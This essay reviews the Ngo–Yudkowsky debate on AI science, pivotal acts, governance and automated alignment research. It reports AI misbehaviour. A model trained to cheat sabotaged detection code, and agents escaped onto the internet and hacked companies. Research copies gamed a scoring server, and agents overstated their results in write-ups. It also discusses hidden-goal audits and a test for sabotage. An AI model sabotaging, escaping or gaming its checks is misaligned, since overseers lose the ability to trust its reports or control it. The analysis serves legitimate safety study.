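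Alpöge contributed much more than the question. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simple setting and guided Claude to the right harder setting. Claude then far outpaced him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So Claude needed help with its hardest problem, but other AI systems had already produced new mathematics with very little help.

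It is still unclear whether the Riemann proof is shallow. Alpöge says some of Claude's suggestions astonished him. One was about how to imitate a device that works in an easier version of the problem but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. That sounds like inventing a new way to represent a question, which Yudkowsky had listed as a sign of depth. But Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that a number theorist thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A system that combined known results on a huge scale might produce a proof that long. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Alpöge's outline made no sense to experts, so mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can judge where its ideas came from.

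The speed of AI progress in mathematics and Go supports the idea, which Ngo borrowed from Yudkowsky, that the range of expert human ability is narrow and AI can cross it quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that a language model first solved a somewhat famous open problem exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write that within a year AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. These cases do not show that narrow AI can progress as quickly in science, because Claude is a general model and Go is not research.

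### What the proof meant to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky reacted to the proof with alarm in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, calling the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade.

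The Riemann hypothesis appears in an old thought experiment about AI risk, which LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People ask an AI to prove the hypothesis, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude found a proof without doing anything like this. A proof therefore does not require an AI that behaves this way, and Yudkowsky had not thought it did. In 2021 he was comfortable with AI proving the hypothesis because he thought proofs were shallower than science and had no path to a pivotal act. His alarm in 2026 therefore depends on the training methods carrying over to other work.

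Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for the proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both, which gives developers an easy source of rewards for training. Few experiments in biology or chemistry offer anything similar.

### Experimental science

The best-known AI successes in protein research came from specialised systems. RFdiffusion, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington introduced in 2022, learned from known protein structures and generates designs for new ones. People decide what a protein should do, then make it and test it in the laboratory. This is what Ngo had in mind when he predicted ever cleverer uses of narrow systems. It does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because RFdiffusion does not choose the research question or invent the concepts used to describe it.

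General models can take on more of that work. In 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, which uses several copies of a language model to propose and criticise hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its leading hypothesis matched what they had found but not yet published. But the team's earlier published work contained part of the answer, and people had already done the experiments. The result is therefore better evidence that a general model can suggest useful hypotheses than that it can carry out a scientific project.

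AI succeeded at mathematics before science, as both men had expected, so the order does not favour either of them. Yudkowsky was right that GPT-4 would not write correct science papers when OpenAI released it in 2023. His forecast for GPT-5 is harder to judge because he had described GPT-3 with more layers and more training, whereas OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the GPT-5 of August 2025 to reason at length before answering. If mathematics papers count as science, people were getting correct ones from AI within his five-year limit, though from systems with this extra training. Ngo was right that AI would prove very hard theorems, but general models proved the hardest of them, whereas he had expected much narrower systems to be enough.

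### Cheating and unintended goals

Yudkowsky's position also implies that the systems people build for hard research will tend to pursue goals that nobody intended. Anthropic reported such behaviour in a general-purpose model in 2025. Researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that allowed such cheating. It learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

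This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that habits learned on one task will spread to others. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the model still cheated. So the same skill could come with very different behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the model had learned to understand the task. That favours Ngo's hope that a model can be capable without having bad motives, at least for a model of that strength.

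*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that training on prediction alone creates a catastrophically misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years earlier, because models trained this way had remained predictors as they grew larger. The researcher was most worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company, but thought in late 2025 that developers had done little of it. Ngo had ranked the dangers in much the same way in 2021. Because there had been so little of this training, the good behaviour of models in 2025 is weak evidence about the case that worried both of them.

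*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes later, more serious incidents, in which AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and onto the internet from May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. These events fit Yudkowsky's prediction that ordinary development would produce powerful abilities and unwanted goals together. They do not show that research requires such goals, because the same models have many abilities besides research, and developers train them to act on computers as well as to solve problems.

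The evidence from formal mathematics is less alarming. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. One programmer's experience cannot rule out that agents do this unasked, but it is relevant because an agent that cared only about having its proof accepted would have a reason to look for such bugs.

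Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that superhuman research had arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, and that Claude had worked hard on the proof without trying to steal someone else's. A reader replied by asking how research differs from broad autonomy. The difference is fairly clear for mathematics, because Claude could find the proof without running a laboratory or managing people. Snider's inference from mathematics to other research is weaker, and his description of Claude working unsupervised for weeks fits poorly with the months of guidance Alpöge gave it.

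A more informative test would compare two models that are equally good at research. Developers would train one only on short problems with checkable answers, and the other on long projects in which it also has to obtain equipment and deal with people. If both models sought resources and resisted correction about equally often, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that research ability and danger are linked. If only the second did, the danger would seem to come from the open-ended training that Ngo feared most.

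## Pivotal acts and the proposal to have AI do alignment research

Yudkowsky also asks what anyone would do with a useful but harmless AI scientist if developers could build one. He thinks somebody has to use an early AGI for a pivotal act, one that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued to Ngo that if a weak, safe AI could devise a plan to save the world, people could probably have devised it themselves and carried it out already. If the plan is too hard for people, the AI has to understand a great deal about the world and search for a plan that would work, which is the kind of thinking he considers dangerous. He told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build "a very safe rock". In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that nobody had found a "pivotal weak act" because there isn't one.

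The first half of the dilemma skips a step. People leave many things undone because they are slow, expensive or unpopular, and a harmless AI could make some of them easy. Yudkowsky also has to claim that none of these things would be enough.

### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's example is melting all the GPUs, which he did not intend as a real plan. In it, an AGI designs tiny machines that copy themselves in the open air, and its operators use them only to melt the GPUs. He uses the example because it needs about the right amount of power and is about as politically unacceptable as any act that would work.

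Yudkowsky did not think this was the easiest pivotal act to do safely. The machines would have to operate in the open world, and its complications would require a great deal of alignment work from their builders. He had another act in mind that he thought was easier to align and just as unacceptable politically, but he did not name it. That makes the second half of the dilemma hard to check, because how much dangerous thinking is necessary depends on what the easiest act requires.

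Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if anyone found a real pivotal act that needed only a machine-readable proof. Such an act would immediately take priority over all other research, he said, although he still would not know how to build the theorem-prover safely. As a hypothetical example, if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, he thought people might save the world with a shallow theorem-prover. He said much the same about an act that needed only excellent pattern recognition. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was not a pivotal act, because it does nothing to stop other people from building dangerous AI.

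### Monitoring, persuasion and treaties

Ngo proposed two acts that rely more on politics. The first was to monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing the other was secretly racing ahead. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not agree to monitoring that strict, and that anything looser would fail once the knowledge spread. He also asked why people would need to wait for AI to do it.

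Ngo's second suggestion was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the most important decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align. That is a good objection to an AI that composes irresistible arguments, but it does not apply when researchers catch a model deceiving its operators and publish what they saw. Ngo was counting on such cases when he wrote on 25 September that he expected the argument for alignment to get much stronger as people found more compelling examples of AI going wrong.

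The same statement contains a rough scale of government effort. From least to most, it runs from banning chemical and biological weapons through the response to COVID, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change and the Apollo programme to the two world wars. Ngo then guessed, calling the guesses "wild speculations", where three measures would fall:

| Measure | Ngo's comparison | Yudkowsky's reply |
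|---|---|---|
| The US and China stop any other country from leading in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons | Closer to the First World War |
| The US and China enforce a ban on AI above some level of autonomy | Climate change | No separate estimate |
| The US and China run a joint AGI project in good faith | Apollo | Strange to rank it above the first, since only two countries have to agree |

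Yudkowsky's reason was that AI makes money, whereas few people wanted chemical weapons and no industry depended on them. To restrict AI, governments would have to close chip factories and computing clusters in countries that profit from them, including American allies, and he thought this would take credible military threats. He compared restricting AI to banning advanced metalworking so that nobody else could build good aeroplanes. He wrote that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that governments would do far less.

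Carl Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, which had little military use. But he thought the comparison with metalworking was wrong if advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power. Metalworkers are everywhere, but the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain that depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. One of those machines has more than 100,000 parts. China had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own supply chain without catching up. Shulman guessed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, it would fail to replace them in two years but succeed in ten.

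On 4 October, Yudkowsky said this had changed his mind somewhat. He now thought governments might be able to control AI chips with First World War levels of cooperation, though perhaps not for long, because other countries could try to copy the supply chain with slightly older technology.

Better software would also weaken the controls. Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed for a fixed task had fallen 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,300 in seven years and about 50 in fourteen. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips much more easily than a room with 50. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers might keep control for the first seven years if AI were otherwise like nuclear weapons. He worried more that a completely new method would force them to track individual GPUs.

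Ngo thought the history of nuclear weapons should make Yudkowsky more hopeful. The details of uranium enrichment turned out to give governments a way to control the bomb, though someone in the 1930s might have predicted that people would be able to build one in their back yards within 30 years of the first. Ngo expected the details of AI to help in the same way. Yudkowsky conceded that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he did not think that having more parts made a technology easier to control. He also argued that AI, unlike a bomb, could produce more and more wealth until it crossed some unmarked threshold and caused a catastrophe.

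Shulman's history of treaties supports both men. Countries wrote verification into their nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, and it worked. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such provisions, because the great powers did not care much about those weapons. After signing it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Shulman imagined governments signing a pleasant statement of AI safety principles and then building dangerous AGI, which Yudkowsky found extremely plausible. The difference between the treaties suggests that inspection can work, but only if governments want it.

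Ngo thought it likely that governments and the wider society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID, and possible but unlikely that they would match the effort on climate change. On his scale, that covers only the first of his three measures. He concluded that he had started the debate too optimistic about governance. He had also found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected, but overall he now thought the risk from AI was higher.

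### Does anyone have to act alone?

Ngo complained that the pivotal-act framework "builds in doom by default" after Yudkowsky asked him to say where his knowledge, not just his ignorance, implied that alignment could succeed. If the world ends unless somebody performs one decisive act, anyone hopeful has to name that act. Someone who expects many smaller efforts to add up cannot name one, so under the framework their view doesn't count as an answer.

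Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, developed a different criticism in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that if the first group to build a safe AGI did nothing and the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he denied that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force. He argued that a laboratory with that plan would frighten its rivals into racing harder and taking more risks. It would also have to hire people willing to attack other companies, who might be hard to trust. Critch thought a laboratory could instead win support for regulation by showing influential outsiders, before it had AGI, what its systems could do. He wanted humanity to have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but not one built by AGI companies.

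Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that several states and companies could each carry out part of a decisive change. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any computers that seem to be running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. He was right about the example, because spreading the work over many institutions does not remove the need to force those who refuse. But his reply does not address Critch's argument that planning to attack rivals makes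 a race more dangerous, which would hold even if a pivotal act turned out to be necessary.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that a process with more participants has more ways to fail and could slow down the most careful developers when they have the least time. He also proposed using AGI to create fast-running copies of human brains, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could monitor the world's AI projects and intervene where necessary. This pivotal act might be less destructive than melting GPUs, but it is hard to see why inventing brain emulation would take less dangerous thinking than inventing nanomachines.

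### Ngo's proposal for alignment research

Ngo's preferred pivotal act was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. If it worked, nobody would have to destroy anything, because developers would know how to build powerful AI safely. But all of them, even those in a hurry, would still have to use that knowledge.

Yudkowsky thought having an AI do alignment research was more dangerous than having it design nanomachines. An AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he wanted to keep a superintelligence away from both. He said that if people could align an AI well enough to trust it with that work, they should use it for some easier pivotal act first. He later called having an AI build a friendly AI a chicken-and-egg problem, because the first AI would already have to be fully aligned.

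The plan is circular only if the AI doing the research has to be as capable as the AI it is trying to align. Ngo thought it could be much weaker, because he expected useful research ability to come well before dangerous agency. People could use such systems to solve the problem of aligning more capable AI before they had to face it. Yudkowsky expected AI to spend less than five years near human level before it could destroy the world, though he was not very sure of this. He also denied that alignment was just a particularly hard scientific problem.

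Writing AI code, one of the two skills that worried Yudkowsky, has since become ordinary for AI. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes AI systems that write AI companies' code and increasingly test and check it too. This shows that AI can write AI code without immediate disaster, though Yudkowsky's warning was about a superintelligence doing so. Clark also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. These grew from tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to tasks that would take about 12 hours in 2026. AI can now do the hours-long work that Ngo had imagined for a safe research system, but at that rate of growth it may soon handle much longer tasks.

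### The laboratories' plans

In August 2022, OpenAI adopted a plan much like Ngo's. Jan Leike and colleagues wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that the company would train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. They argued that this required only human-level ability in the relevant areas, and that language models suited the work because they did not pursue goals of their own. They also believed that people would find alignment research much easier to evaluate than to produce.

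In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the Superalignment team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a target of four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it started. Leike complained that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The team's dissolution is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the plan could work.

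The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. People will be in the supervisor's position when they try to align AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured how much of the difference between the two it recovered:

recovered share = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

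The best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap. On language tasks, with the best training method, GPT-4 usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Anthropic later gave this problem to AI. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 0.23 of the difference. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for a total of about 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. This is the best evidence so far for Ngo's proposal, since the subject was alignment and the AI did much better than the human researchers. But the copies could submit their ideas to a server for scoring, and some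 found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. When Anthropic tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

AI has also helped with checking. In 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent discovered the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers could tell which answers were correct because they had planted the goal, but they would have no known answer to compare against if a model had acquired its goal by accident.

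OpenAI returned to the larger ambition in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could work on alignment, but it could also make AI more capable, which would leave less time for alignment work.

### Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky's dilemma most directly. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025) he described a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly speed up safety work but, given the precautions people take, cannot disempower humanity. He thought people should try to reach this range and stay in it as long as possible, slowing AI development if necessary. Precautions let people use a more capable system than they could otherwise risk.

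In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considered how automating this research could fail. People might be unable to tell good research from bad, the AI might deliberately do poor work or hide mistakes in it, or there might be too little time. He was more hopeful about experimental work, where people can test results, than about conceptual work, such as arguing that a method will still hold for an AI far more capable than any that exists. He suggested automating the experiments first and using the results, on AI's motives and on evaluation, to make the conceptual work safer.

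Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the approach in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allowed that fairly weak AI might help researchers understand what happens inside neural networks, but wrote that seeing a problem inside an AI is different from knowing how to fix it. They argued that an AI able to solve the whole alignment problem would have to be too intelligent to trust, and that people could not check its solution because the field is too immature for experts to agree on what a good one looks like.

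Their objection about trust assumes that alignment needs a mind well beyond the best human researchers. If it mostly needs a lot of competent work, many copies of a human-level system could supply that, and Carlsmith's range may be wide enough. Their objection about checking is stronger because it applies to weak systems too. Even ten thousand proposals would be of little use to people who cannot recognise a good solution.

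### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Most tests of AI research ability use problems whose answers a computer can score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on these problems is weak evidence of ability to do the rest of the work. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research at a leading company into more than sixty tasks, which shows how much else the work involves.

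Kirgis and colleagues tried to test the open-ended part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but they knew the problems far better than ordinary reviewers would have.

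Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) measured how close models could come to inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

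Both results count against the idea that AI in 2026 could take over alignment research from people, and they make Anthropic's success look more like an exception. They are also relevant to OpenAI's old assumption that checking research is easy. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their write-ups, and Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the gains itself. To check the research, Kirgis and colleagues needed people who had already worked on the same question. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a method will control a much more capable AI has no such measurement and no colleague who already knows the answer.

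Neither test examined whether an AI would sabotage research that might lead people to change its goals or restrict it. The agents failed at ordinary AI research, where they had no obvious reason to hold back. Researchers could test for sabotage by giving a model alignment problems they have already solved, only some of which threaten its goals, and comparing how well it does on the two kinds. That would work only while researchers can still solve the problems themselves.
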